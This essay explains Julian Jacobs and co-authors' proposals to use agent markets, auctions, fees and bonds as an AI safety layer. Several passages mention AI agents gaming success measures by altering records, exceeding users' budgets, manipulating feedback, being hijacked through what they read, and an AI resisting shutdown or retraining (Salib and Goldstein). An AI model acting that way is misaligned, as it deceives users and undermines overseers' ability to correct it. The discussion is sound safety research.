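# Julian Jacobs on markets and economic institutions as a route to AI safety

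## Julian Jacobs's papers and the two fields they draw on

Julian Jacobs is a political economist and a co-author of Google DeepMind papers on how to keep large populations of AI agents safe. An AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts on its own, often on behalf of a person or firm. It might book a hotel room, buy a dataset or pay another agent to do part of a job. Most research on AI safety tries to make one system behave well. Jacobs and his co-authors argue that once many agents trade with one another, people also have to design the rules of the economy in which the agents trade. Their proposal draws on two older fields, mechanism design and cooperative AI. Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to design rules so that self-interested participants produce a result the designer wants. Cooperative AI is research on how AI agents can work well with one another and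 with people when their interests differ.

Jacobs is a doctoral candidate in politics at Oxford. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's profile *Julian Jacobs*, he studies how AI affects labour markets, inequality, worker retraining and political behaviour, and he has worked for Google DeepMind, the Centre for the Governance of AI and the Brookings Institution. It is unclear whether he still works at Google DeepMind. The 2025 papers list it as his affiliation, and the author's note to his essay *AI & the Retraining Challenge* describes him as an AI policy researcher there. The Oxford profile says that he "has worked" there, as does *Julian Jacobs*, a page from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, which lists him as a Google Public Policy Fellow. The three notes are undated, and the doctorate is the only current position they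 agree on.

Two papers make the argument about agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (September 2025), by Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin, Joel Leibo, Jacobs, William Cunningham, Iason Gabriel and Simon Osindero, is about the sandbox economy, a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025, later revised), by Tomašev, Franklin, Jacobs, Sébastien Krier and Osindero, treats such markets as a safeguard in case general intelligence arises from many less general agents working together, which the paper calls patchwork AGI. Franklin and other Google DeepMind researchers also wrote *AI Agent Traps* (2026), which warns that outsiders can turn what an agent reads against it, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI agents*.

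Jacobs's position on agent markets comes from his joint papers, while his solo work concerns labour and inequality. *AI labor displacement and the limits of worker retraining* (Jacobs, 2025) reviewed the record of US public retraining and advised policymakers not to count on it. One randomised trial of a Reagan-era programme found no significant gain in employment or earnings. His longer retraining essay describes the current US programme, which gives people vouchers to choose among roughly 7,000 providers and 75,000 courses. Jacobs reports that the choice overwhelms people because they lack comparable data on how each course performs. This is relevant to the later papers because the programme is a market that a government deliberately designed, and such a market can fail for lack of information even when its incentives seem sensible.

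### Rules between agents

In their joint papers, Jacobs and his co-authors argue that when many agents act for many people, safety depends on the rules between agents as well as on each agent. Suppose two personal assistants, each entirely loyal to its owner, try to book the same room for the same night. Their loyalty does not settle who gets the room, and more loyalty would only make each assistant press harder. Jacobs and his co-authors conclude that aligning a single agent in isolation is no longer a realistic picture of the problem once that agent deals with others whose users want something else.

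*Distributional AGI Safety* adds a second reason. The usual alignment methods, such as training a model on human ratings of its answers, assume a single system that a developer can test and correct before release. A group of agents can do things that nobody could have predicted by testing each one alone. The agents may collude or fail to coordinate, and it may be hard to tell which of them was responsible. Jacobs and his co-authors therefore describe the task as closer to governing a system of agents than to aligning one mind. Their proposal still requires each agent to meet safety standards before it enters the market.

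The first reason seems to me the firmer of the two, since it needs no forecast about emergent intelligence.

 It holds as soon as two people with different wishes each have a competent assistant.

### Mechanism design and the second-price auction

Economists have long studied how to settle such conflicts without requiring the parties to be generous or even honest by nature. The standard example is the second-price auction, which William Vickrey analysed in 1961. Each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins the lot and pays the second-highest bid. Suppose the lot is worth 70 to a bidder whose strongest rival bids 40. If she bids 70, she wins, pays 40 and gains 30.

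No other bid can do better than 70. Her bid determines whether she wins, but not the price she pays, which is the highest rival bid, *r*. She gains 70 − *r* if she wins and nothing if she loses. She should therefore want to win whenever *r* is below 70 and lose whenever it is above, which is what happens if she bids 70.

- If she bids 90, the change matters only when *r* lies between 70 and 90. She then wins at a loss. At *r* = 80 she pays 80 for something worth 70 to her.
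- If she bids 50, the change matters only when *r* lies between 50 and 70. She then misses a purchase she would have been glad to make. At *r* = 60 she gives up a gain of 10.

For every other value of *r* she gets the same result as with an honest bid. She doesn't need to know anything about her rivals or trust them. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the winner pays her own bid, so a bid of 70 would earn her nothing even if she won. She would want to bid just above 40, but would have to guess that number.

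Auctions are attractive for AI agents because the operator does not need to look inside them. Even if two agents come from different developers and have nothing in common, the auction will still reveal which of them has the higher value to report. Payment makes this possible. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that if three or more options can win a vote and voters may rank them in any order, every fixed voting rule that does not give the decision to one person will sometimes reward a false ballot. Charging people for what they get is one way around that result, which is a reason to use markets.

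The proof also requires the designer to make several assumptions. One is that the figure of 70 is correct. An agent that has misread its owner will honestly report the wrong number, and the auction cannot detect the error. Another is that the bidders act separately. If the bidder at 40 has agreed to stay away, the winner pays whatever the third bidder offered, and the seller bears the loss. A bid also measures willingness to pay, which depends on wealth as well as need. *Virtual Agent Economies* addresses this by proposing auctions in which every user starts with the same budget.

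A single lot with sealed bids is also one of the simplest kinds of market. Jacobs and his co-authors do not claim that the theory already covers large agent populations. They write that how mechanism design can influence whether agents organise themselves through competition or deliberate cooperation "remains a key open problem".

### Cooperative AI

Mechanism design usually assumes players who know what they want and play well, whereas much of cooperative AI studies how agents that learn by trial and error come to behave toward one another. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020), by Allan Dafoe and colleagues, set out an agenda for the field. Leibo, a Google DeepMind researcher and co-author of the paper, had already been running experiments with learning agents for several years.

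In 2017 Julien Perolat, Leibo and colleagues put simulated agents into a small video-game world to gather apples. Apples grew back faster where other apples remained nearby, and a patch picked bare never recovered. Each agent learned separately, was rewarded only for apples, and could fire a beam that put a rival out of play for a while. Harvesting quickly benefited each agent but depleted the apples for all of them, a problem economists call the tragedy of the commons. With further learning some groups did better, partly because agents learned to drive others off, which eased the pressure on the apples. Nobody had written rules for harvesting, and the arrangement that emerged favoured agents that could keep others out, so sustainability could come with inequality. Jacobs and his co-authors cite the work as a study of agents balancing use of a common resource against its upkeep, in a setting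 inspired by the political scientist Elinor Ostrom.

Melting Pot, a set of tests that Leibo and colleagues released in 2021 and extended the following year, measures how agents trained in a game behave with partners they have never met. The first version had more than 80 test scenarios, on subjects such as reciprocity and resource sharing. An agent that cooperates well with copies of itself may be unable to protect itself from a partner that cheats, or may treat a willing partner as an enemy. Agents would regularly meet unfamiliar partners in any market open to agents from many developers.

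In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues had an AI system design a rule for sharing out the returns in an investment game played by people. Players in groups of four began with unequal sums and chose how much to put into a common fund, which grew and was then divided among them. Suppose the fund multiplies every coin by 1.6 and splits the result equally. A player who puts in one coin gets back 0.4, so each does best by contributing nothing, although all four would gain if everyone contributed.

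Players tried different rules for sharing out the fund and voted on which they preferred. As Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) describe in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, the researchers trained neural networks to imitate the players' votes, then used a learning system to search for a rule that would win as many simulated votes as possible. The rule it found won a majority among new human participants. It partly offset the initial inequality and penalised players who held back their money.

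In this experiment an AI system did the mechanism design, and of the three experiments it is the closest to what Jacobs and his co-authors want. The result shows that an AI system can find a popular rule for a small game. But popularity is a limited standard, because when one player starts rich and three start poor, a rule can win the vote by treating the rich player badly.

These experiments are much simpler than a real agent economy. The first two used small neural networks in toy worlds, and the third used a simple online game. Jacobs and his co-authors acknowledge that methods developed for small groups, or for agents whose training and internal states the researcher controls, may not work in an economy where a large share of humanity have their own assistants.

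### Norms as an alternative to prices

Leibo's recent work focuses less on rules that a designer sets and more on norms that a community maintains. In a 2022 experiment, separate from the voting study, Raphael Köster, Leibo and colleagues had simulated agents forage for berries, including one kind whose poison acted after a delay. The agents learned to avoid it better when others punished them for eating it. They did better still when the group also punished eating a harmless berry, because enforcing that pointless rule gave them practice in enforcing the useful one.

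*A theory of appropriateness* builds a general account around this sort of behaviour. Leibo and colleagues define a sanction as anything said or done that conveys social approval or disapproval. A norm exists where people across a wide group, including strangers, habitually approve or disapprove of the same conduct. Laws are norms that people can state in words. Other norms are hard to state, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. The theory does not require norms to be fair or efficient, and Leibo and colleagues accept that norms can sustain bad behaviour.

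Leibo and colleagues therefore propose that an AI developer supply a base model with fundamental safeguards, from which communities and app makers branch off their own versions. A single standard would be too strict for a comedy-writing assistant or too loose for a customer-service agent. A community could write explicit rules for its version. It could also let the system learn continually from members' approval and disapproval, which software would detect in their ordinary conversations. The obvious danger is that a community's norms may be vile. Leibo and colleagues give the example of an extremist network that instructs its chatbot to deny the Holocaust, but they offer no general rule for when the base developer should step in.

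In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) turn the proposal into a criticism of alignment research. They argue that much of this research assumes rational people with enough time and information would converge on one set of values, which AI could then adopt. They doubt this and treat disagreement as permanent. They therefore propose four design principles: AI systems should have rich information about their setting, communities should be able to customise them, they should keep learning as norms change, and authority over them should be spread among many overlapping bodies. The paper compares society to a quilt of unlike patches, stitched together by conventions, courts and property rights.

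The argument is least convincing on power. One objection is that a strong AI system might manipulate the feedback it learns from. Leibo and colleagues reply that designers should build decentralised feedback that grows stronger under attack, but they don't say how.

The quilt paper shares some co-authors with the market papers: Leibo, Cunningham and Osindero also worked on *Virtual Agent Economies*, and Krier and Osindero on *Distributional AGI Safety*, which Leibo did not co-write. In both lines of work, the researchers expect conflict between agents to last and look to institutions to contain it. Each also borrows from the other. Markets need property rights and reputations, which depend first on shared convention and only then on price. The 2024 theory relies on something like a market among communities: users leave groups whose AI behaves badly and join others, so groups compete to maintain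 good norms. Leibo and colleagues note that this works only if leaving is easy, and people with close ties to a community may find it hard.

Prices change which actions are profitable, whereas norms change which actions agents treat as acceptable. Leibo and colleagues illustrate the difference with two ways of getting people to forecast accurately. In a prediction market, poor forecasters lose money, which gives them a reason to improve. In a forecasting community, members share standards of good practice and admire those who follow them and blame those who don't.

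The choice matters because a price can displace a norm. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini found in 2000 that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, more parents came late. One reading is that parents stopped seeing lateness as an imposition on the staff and began to see it as a service they could pay for. A market that charges agents for harmful conduct runs a similar risk, since an agent with enough money can treat the charge as a cost of business. Still, a charge can work on any agent that responds to costs, whoever built it, whereas a norm works only on agents that have learned it. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Jacobs and his co-authors write that fair outcomes may come from a process outside the agents or from an aversion to unfairness within them, and that different uses may call for different methods.

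## How markets could settle conflicts between agents

*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev, Jacobs and colleagues, suggests that AI assistants could settle conflicts by bidding in a currency made for AI agents. If two assistants want the same holiday flat for the same week, the winner compensates the loser, which can spend the currency on a request that matters more to its own user. How safe such trading is depends on how far problems among the agents can spread to people.

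### Planned or spontaneous, sealed or permeable

Jacobs and his co-authors classify sandbox economies by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is either planned or spontaneous, meaning that it arose as a by-product of many firms deploying agents. Its permeability is how far events inside it can affect the human economy, and the reverse. A laboratory market where agents trade play money is planned and almost sealed. Agents that shop with their users' bank cards form a spontaneous, permeable economy, the kind Jacobs and his co-authors expect to prevail unless someone intervenes. In the extreme case, AI agents take part in the human economy and have no separate one.

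Current practice fits the forecast. Liang and Xu report in *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) that Walmart uses negotiating agents from the firm Pactum to settle small contracts with thousands of suppliers.

No single firm or government controls permeability, because it depends on everyone who connects agents to banks, shops and employers. Suppose all firms would be safer if their agents paid only in a closed currency. A firm that let its agents pay in dollars could serve more customers, while most of the added risk would fall on others. Every firm has this incentive, so they may never adopt the closed currency even if all of them want it. Thomas Schelling, whom the paper cites, described this kind of problem in 1973 among ice-hockey players, who might welcome a rule requiring helmets but not wear one when others don't.

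Nobody outside a perfectly sealed economy could benefit from what its agents did, so Jacobs and his co-authors look for partial barriers. One is a separate currency for agents, with people supervising its exchange for ordinary money. They also expect regulators to treat sectors differently, so agents for high-risk work might first have to pass tests in a sealed market.

They give the flash crash of May 2010 as a warning. US share prices collapsed within minutes and then largely recovered, as trading programs reacted to one another faster than any person could step in. Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues, whose 2017 study the paper cites, found that a large automated selling program had put the market under pressure, and that the fastest traders did not change their pattern of trading as prices fell. So a market can crash while many of its programs carry on as usual. In a permeable agent economy,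 a similar collapse could reach people's savings and firms' supplies.

### Why a market and not a central planner

A planner directing millions of agents would need to know what every user wants, how badly, and what each would give up to get it. Jacobs and his co-authors argue that this is too much for any single coordinator. A market needs only bids, and prices rise where many users want the same thing. Jacobs and his co-authors do not reject central oversight, and suggest that markets and planners could work side by side at different scales.

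Markets can also pass credit back along a chain of agents. Suppose a travel assistant answers its user with help from a flight-data agent, which bought a weather forecast from a third agent. The user sees only the assistant, but Jacobs and his co-authors want a system that traces the value of the answer back through the chain and rewards each agent for how useful its part was. This would give agents a reason to improve and specialise.

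It is hard to decide how much of the payment each agent should get. If the answer is worth 12 credits to the user, and worthless if any of the three agents drops out, then each agent's participation adds 12 credits of value. Paying each one for the value it adds would cost 36 credits. In practice each agent would probably charge the next one, and the split would depend on who bargained best.

Their most surprising argument comes from a study of traffic. In *When Competition Helps*, Geffner, Karpas and Tennenholtz (2025) studied firms that choose routes for self-driving cars. In a simple example, two roads connect the same towns. The upper road always takes 60 minutes, and the lower road takes 60 minutes multiplied by the share of cars that use it. If drivers choose for themselves, they all end up on the lower road and the trip takes an hour. The best split sends half the cars each way. Half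 the trips then take 60 minutes and half take 30, for an average of 45. On any single day, however, a driver on the upper road could save time by switching.

Over many days, firms can keep the even split going by rotating their cars between the roads and retaliating when anyone cheats. To retaliate, each firm spends several days choosing the routes that are best for its own cars. It counts the delay that an extra car causes to its own fleet but ignores the delay to its rivals' fleets, so the lower road is more crowded when there are more firms. With *n* firms of equal size, *n*/(*n* + 1) of the cars take the lower road.

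| Number of equal firms | Share of cars on the lower road during retaliation | Time on the lower road |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 30 minutes |
| 2 | 2/3 | 40 minutes |
| 4 | 4/5 | 48 minutes |

A driver who follows instructions averages 45 minutes. With two firms, a driver who cheats by always taking the lower road needs at most 40 minutes, so cheating saves time even during retaliation. With four firms, the same driver needs 48 minutes during retaliation, so cheating is no longer worthwhile for anyone who cares enough about future trips.

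Geffner and colleagues proved that the best split can last if every firm controls less than a quarter of the cars. It cannot last with only one or two firms, or if one firm controls more than half. The second result assumes that firms will not retaliate in ways that hurt everyone, including themselves. The proofs cover only this two-road network, but the researchers conjecture that larger networks have similar thresholds.

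The result supports having several planners, but it isn't evidence about prices, because nobody in the model pays anybody. The firms also cooperate by threatening to retaliate, which is how cartels keep prices high. These threats help clear the roads in the model, but could hurt customers in another market.

### Equal budgets and the envy test

Jacobs and his co-authors take the idea of an auction with equal budgets from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who asked in 1981 what it would mean to give everyone an equal share of resources. As Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) describes it, his thought experiment begins on a desert island where nobody owns anything. Everyone receives the same purchasing power and bids for the island's resources. The division passes Dworkin's "envy test" if nobody would choose another person's bundle over their own, regardless of whether anyone feels envious.

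In the version for AI agents, users receive equal amounts of agent currency. Their agents then bid, with permission, for shared resources such as computing power, datasets or a place at the front of a queue. The comparison of bundles includes any unspent currency.

Suppose Ana and Ben each have 100 credits, and their agents bid for them on two lots, a beach flat and a computing slot. The highest bidder for each lot wins it and pays the second-highest bid. Ana values the flat at 70 credits and the slot at 20, while Ben values the flat at 40 and the slot at 50. If both agents bid these values, Ana gets the flat for 40 and Ben gets the slot for 20. But if Ana has a weaker agent that misjudges her wishes and bids only 30 for the flat, Ben gets the flat for 30 and the slot for 20.

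| | Final bundle | Worth to its owner | Worth of the other person's bundle to the same owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, accurate bids | Flat and 60 credits | 130 | 100 |
| Ben, accurate bids | Slot and 80 credits | 130 | 100 |
| Ana, after her agent's low bid | 100 credits | 100 | 140 |
| Ben, after her agent's low bid | Flat, slot and 50 credits | 140 | 100 |

With accurate bids, neither Ana nor Ben wants to swap bundles. After the low bid, Ana would prefer Ben's bundle, even though their budgets are still equal. The flat also goes to the person who values it less, which wastes 30 credits of value.

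The first outcome did not depend on the particular numbers. When bids are honest, whoever loses a lot values it at no more than the winner paid, so they would not want it at that price. This assumes that nobody runs out of credits and that a lot's value to a bidder doesn't depend on what else they win. If Ana wanted the flat only together with a flight, separate auctions could leave her with one but not the other.

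Dworkin wanted a division that reflects people's choices but not their luck. *Liberalism, justice, and markets* (2000) describes such a division as "ambition-sensitive" but not "endowment-sensitive". Someone who prefers a beach flat to computing time should pay for that preference, but no one should lose out for having less natural talent. He knew that an auction alone could not achieve this, so he proposed asking how much insurance people would buy against disability or lack of talent if they all faced the same risk, and using taxes to compensate the unlucky at that level. A similar scheme could compensate users who have weak agents, if someone could measure how much those users had lost as a result.

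Keeping budgets equal also means preventing anyone from collecting more than one, so Jacobs and his co-authors propose that users prove they are distinct human beings, perhaps through an iris scan or vouching by people already in the system. They acknowledge that the auction would leave out people who have no agent or do not want one, and that better agents may bid more cleverly.

### Agents of unequal skill

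The evidence they cite on this comes from bargaining. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models haggle over electronics, vehicles and houses. Buyer and seller both knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The researchers compared unequal pairs of agents with equally strong pairs. Weaker buyers paid up to about 2% more. Weaker sellers earned 9.5% less on average, and the worst, GPT-3.5, earned 14.13% less. These figures measure the sale price, so the percentage loss of profit would be larger.

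Some of the weaker agents also broke their users' instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded its user's budget in 11.76% of cases, against 0.53% for DeepSeek-V3, the lowest rate among the large models in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. Other buyers revealed a generous budget when the seller asked, and then paid more than the retail price. That is a difficulty for a scheme in which everyone knows how much everyone else started with. The models in the study are now old, and the deals were simulated.

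Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used newer models and real belongings. The company gave 69 employees $100 each to spend and let its Claude agents trade for them without asking for approval. It ran the market four times, and the trades in one run were real. In two of the runs, each participant had an even chance of getting Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model, or the smaller Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was only $12.

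This is close to a trial of equal budgets with unequal agents, and the people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. They rated their deals as fair as everyone else rated theirs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the result they got with Haiku. The participants were volunteers from one company, but the finding gives some reason to doubt that people will drop a bad agent on their own.

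However, a simple ranking of models does not predict who will win. Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations in which the buyer had information about likely demand for a product and the seller did not. Against the same OpenAI seller, switching the buyer from GPT-5.2 to the smaller GPT-5-mini cut the buyer's share of the gains from 37.9% to 35.2%. But Alibaba's most capable Qwen model kept only 27% of the gains when it sold to other companies' models, the worst result of any top model in that role.

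Giving everyone the same agent would not guarantee an even split either. When models bargained with copies of themselves, the buyer took on average 70% of the gains with Qwen models and 40% with OpenAI's. Instructions mattered even more in this experiment. The level of patience specified in each side's prompt accounted for 90% of the variation that Liang and Xu could attribute to their design. In Project Deal, by contrast, telling an agent to bargain hard made no significant difference.

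These experiments all concern haggling, which rewards tactics. A second-price auction rewards honest bids, so it could narrow the gap between strong and weak agents. That is a better argument for auctions than equal budgets alone, though it does not apply to an agent like Ana's, which misunderstands what its user wants.

### Krier's case for cheap bargaining

Séb Krier, a co-author of *Distributional AGI Safety*, is more hopeful about bargaining. His essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, written in a personal capacity, builds on the economist Ronald Coase's argument that a polluter and a neighbour could reach a deal that suits both if bargaining cost nothing. In practice, finding everyone affected, agreeing terms and enforcing them costs a great deal, so governments impose blunt rules. Krier expects AI agents to make such deals cheap. For example, if the residents of a street, one of whom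 has a child with asthma, charged a high fee for diesel fumes, a delivery truck's agent could pay the fee or take another road.

One difficulty is that an owner may hold out for an absurd price. Krier proposes that homeowners facing a developer form a club. Each privately enters the lowest sum they would accept, and software turns the figures into a single offer at a common price. He argues that inflating one's figure would not bring a bigger payment, but this is true only for owners whose figures do not set the price. If three owners would accept 10, 20 and 30 and all must agree, the common price has to reach 30. The third owner can enter 45 and gain 15, provided the developer will pay the higher price. Krier also proposes charging people a percentage of whatever price they claim, which would make inflating it more expensive.

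Krier accepts that bargaining cannot decide who starts with which right. Residents and a noisy bar can reach a deal whether the residents have a right to quiet or the bar has a right to make noise, but the starting right determines who must pay and who ends up richer. Krier leaves that choice to law and democratic politics. He also leaves catastrophic threats to the state, since nobody can bargain with a person who intends to release a pathogen.

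Krier suggests addressing inequality with publicly funded agents for people who cannot afford one, like public defenders or school vouchers. He expects competition to expose agents that serve their users badly. But the employees in Project Deal could not tell when they had the weaker agent, so a voucher scheme would probably also need someone to test the agents and publish the results.

### Missions and local currencies

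Jacobs and his co-authors also want to use markets to direct agents toward goals that no single user would pay for. They take the term "mission economy" from the economist Mariana Mazzucato, who argues that governments should organise investment around large public aims. In their version, a public body might reward agents in a special currency for progress on problems such as climate change or pandemics.

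They cite five criticisms of mission policies, made by Julian Kirchherr and colleagues in 2023:

- Planners treat a contested or complicated goal as simple and obviously good.
- They rely too much on direction from the top.
- They hear from too narrow a set of participants.
- They pick winning firms or technologies in advance.
- They overlook side effects, as when an environmental mission holds back growth in poor countries.

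Jacobs and his co-authors propose paying for outcomes and leaving the method open. This helps avoid choosing a favored approach in advance, but it does not settle who chooses the mission. It also gives agents a reason to manipulate the measure of success. An agent that earns credits for lower recorded emissions may find it easier to change the records than to cut emissions. Jacobs and his co-authors warn that agents may collect rewards without doing the intended work.

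Community currencies apply the same idea on a smaller scale. Towns, charities and companies already issue money that people can spend only within a group, and some schemes let members earn credit for hours of help. Separate currencies for agents could serve separate local goals and keep a failure in one market from spreading to the rest. Early studies of the human versions found stronger social ties, but also obstacles to adoption. People want more help than others offer, and hoarding stops the money from circulating. Designers must also decide whether members may exchange the currency for ordinary money. This raises the permeability problem again, because a ban keeps the benefits local but makes the currency less useful.

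### Who owns the money

In the Dworkin-style auction, the budget belongs to the user and the agent only bids with it. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, go further and propose letting advanced AI systems own property, make contracts and sue for harm, as companies can. They propose this for the sake of human safety and do not assume that the systems are conscious.

Salib and Goldstein begin with an AI as capable as a person whose goals partly conflict with those of its owner. Under current law the owner can switch it off or retrain it, so the AI has reason to resist, and its resistance gives people more reason to shut it down. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither attacked.

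Trade could change this. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each side gets 3 if both keep the peace and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets 5 and its victim gets 0. Attacking is then the better choice whatever the other side does. If trade adds 4 to each side's payoff when both keep the peace, peace with a peaceful partner is worth 7, more than the 5 from attacking. A side that expects an attack still does better by attacking, since 1 is better than 0, so trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

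Salib and Goldstein argue that a treaty between people and AI systems would not do the same job, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to enforce it. They also doubt that a right not to be switched off would be enough, because people could not credibly promise to honour it and it would benefit one side at the other's expense. Small contracts benefit both sides and can be repeated. For instance, a company might offer an AI computing power in return for a cancer treatment. The AI must be able to keep what it earns, or it has no reason to make another deal.

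The two proposals address different situations. Jacobs and his co-authors want agents to represent their users, and an agent that could spend its earnings on its own aims would have a conflict of interest with its user. Salib and Goldstein assume that the conflict already exists. The peace they propose also depends on people having something that a more capable AI would still want to buy. They expect people to have something to sell for longer than many think, because even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some work to humans and spending its time on more valuable tasks.

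## Markets as a safety layer for large groups of agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Jacobs and his co-authors also propose using the rules of the agent market to keep a group of agents under control, even if the group becomes far more capable than any of its members.

### The patchwork hypothesis

Jacobs and his co-authors think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task humans routinely do, may first arrive as patchwork AGI, assembled from less general agents. In their example, a coordinating agent writes a financial report after asking a second agent to find company filings, a third to extract the figures and a fourth to analyse them in code. Together the agents can produce a report that none of them could produce alone.

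They expect this for economic reasons. A model that can do everything is expensive to run, and most jobs need only a small part of its ability. Firms will therefore buy cheap specialist models, along with software that sends each job to the right one. AGI could appear without anyone setting out to build it, once enough of these specialists are working together, and perhaps before anyone notices.

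Overseers would therefore have to watch for signs of its arrival. Jacobs and his co-authors suggest looking for a sudden jump in a group's ability to solve problems, especially if the group is also gathering resources and coordinating more closely. Software would map which agents deal with one another and look for a cluster that is turning into an "intelligence core". But a cluster's members may keep changing, because owners can copy or delete agents and agents can create helpers.

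The economic argument depends on the cost of coordination. Suppose a generalist charges 30 credits for a job. Three specialists charge 4 credits each, and finding them, checking their work and combining it costs another 6, for a total of 18. If the price of running any model falls to a quarter but coordination still costs 6, the generalist charges 7.5 credits and the specialist route costs 9. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if current trends continue, so the specialists' price advantage in this example could disappear within a year. Coordination may get cheaper too, since agents can do much of it themselves.

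### The premise in late 2026

Single models have become much more general since the paper first appeared in December 2025. Jacobs and his co-authors wrote that models could complete tasks of less than three hours. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long a skilled person would need to complete it, and finds the length at which a model has an even chance of success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives a figure of about 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks in November. That month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research were also getting harder to measure.

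Models still have gaps in their abilities. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But a patchwork of agents can fill a gap only if one of them has the missing ability, so agents can't buy good judgment from each other if every model has poor judgment.

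Large groups of agents have nonetheless solved hard problems. In September 2026, OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid motion can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes about 10,000 agents reaching the answer some 88 hours after the first agents started. A smaller group of nearly 100 had already solved a related problem in about 50 hours. OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million, according to Live Science's *'Why would you ruin your career?'*.

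All the agents ran on the same internal model, so this was not a patchwork of specialists. It was not a market either, because OpenAI gave different versions of the problem to separate groups and moved agents over from other problems once Navier–Stokes looked promising. OpenAI also used its coding tool, Codex, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

Genewein and colleagues observe that today's groups of agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. They still list agent groups as one of four possible paths from AGI to superintelligence, alongside larger scale, new kinds of AI, and AI that speeds up AI research. Franklin co-wrote both this paper and *Distributional AGI Safety*, so it is not independent support. Genewein and colleagues also leave open whether markets or central direction will organise such groups. Copies of one model can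 exchange information much faster than people can, so an AI chief executive might deal directly with every worker and need few managers.

Central direction suited the Navier–Stokes project because all the agents had the same goal, whereas assistants in a market serve users with rival wishes. But the project also shows a limit to using markets for safety, because nobody in it bought or sold anything and so there were no transactions to which a market could apply fees or penalties. If the most capable groups of agents work inside laboratories, safety will depend more on regulation and on controls over each agent.

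### Four layers of protection

Jacobs and his co-authors propose four layers of protection, so that one layer can catch what another misses.

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | Make harmful behaviour costly and limit its spread | Fees, bonds, identities, circuit breakers |
| Baseline agent safety | Keep unreliable agents out | Alignment, resistance to attack, a reliable way to stop an agent |
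| Monitoring and oversight | Notice new dangers and respond | Live tracking of risk, trained human overseers, repeated test attacks |
| Regulation | Assign responsibility from outside the market | Liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements |

Alignment is one of the standards that each agent must meet before it may trade in the market. The plan therefore still depends on the kind of research that Jacobs and his co-authors criticise as too narrow.

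They also argue that a group of agents may be easier to govern than a single powerful system. Developers have to understand what happens inside a single system to control it, whereas market regulators can watch the messages and payments that pass between agents. Tamper-proof records would let regulators trace a harmful result to the decision that caused it.

The Princeton economist Brunnermeier (2026) gives a reason for doubt in *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, arguing that if one AI trader is hard to understand, the combined behaviour of many is harder still. Records can show that one agent paid another, but the reason may remain hidden inside both agents. Such records are likely to help more with assigning blame after a failure than with predicting one.

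### Fees for harm to others

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is missing from its price. In 1920 the economist Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that impose such costs. Jacobs and his co-authors apply Pigou's idea to a database that many agents share. An agent that fills it with near-duplicates makes every other agent's searches slower and less accurate, so they suggest a fee that is higher the more closely a new entry resembles existing ones.

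Suppose the fee is 0.01 credits per entry, multiplied by the share of the entry that is redundant. An agent that adds 1,000 entries pays 9.5 credits if they are 95% redundant and 1 credit if they are 10% redundant. If it expects to earn 5 credits from the entries, it will upload them only in the second case.

The right rate depends on how many others use the database. If a fully redundant entry costs each of them 0.0001 credits in extra searching, a rate of 0.01 is correct for 100 users. With 1,000 users, the harm is ten times as large, so the fee should be too.

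Redundancy is also an imperfect measure of harm. If two weather stations independently report the same temperature, the second report is nearly a duplicate, but it makes the first more credible. A false report may be highly original and so attract a low fee. Jacobs and his co-authors accept that redundancy is sometimes useful, and say that using the fee more widely would require ways to estimate the value of information for each kind of problem.

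They also suggest a tiny tax on every interaction to discourage agents from flooding others with offers or requests. At 0.001 credits a message, an assistant that sends 200 messages would pay 0.2 credits, while a spammer that sends a million would pay 1,000. But useful work can also require many messages. OpenAI counted 2.7 million in its Navier–Stokes effort, which would have cost 2,700 credits at this rate. Jacobs and his co-authors acknowledge that such taxes have risks and downsides.

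### Bonds, identity and reputation

Fees suit harm that software can measure as it happens, but for cheating that overseers only sometimes catch, Jacobs and his co-authors propose a bond. An agent deposits money with a neutral party before taking on a high-stakes job. If an independent AI overseer finds that the agent acted maliciously or negligently, the money goes to the victim or to an insurance pool.

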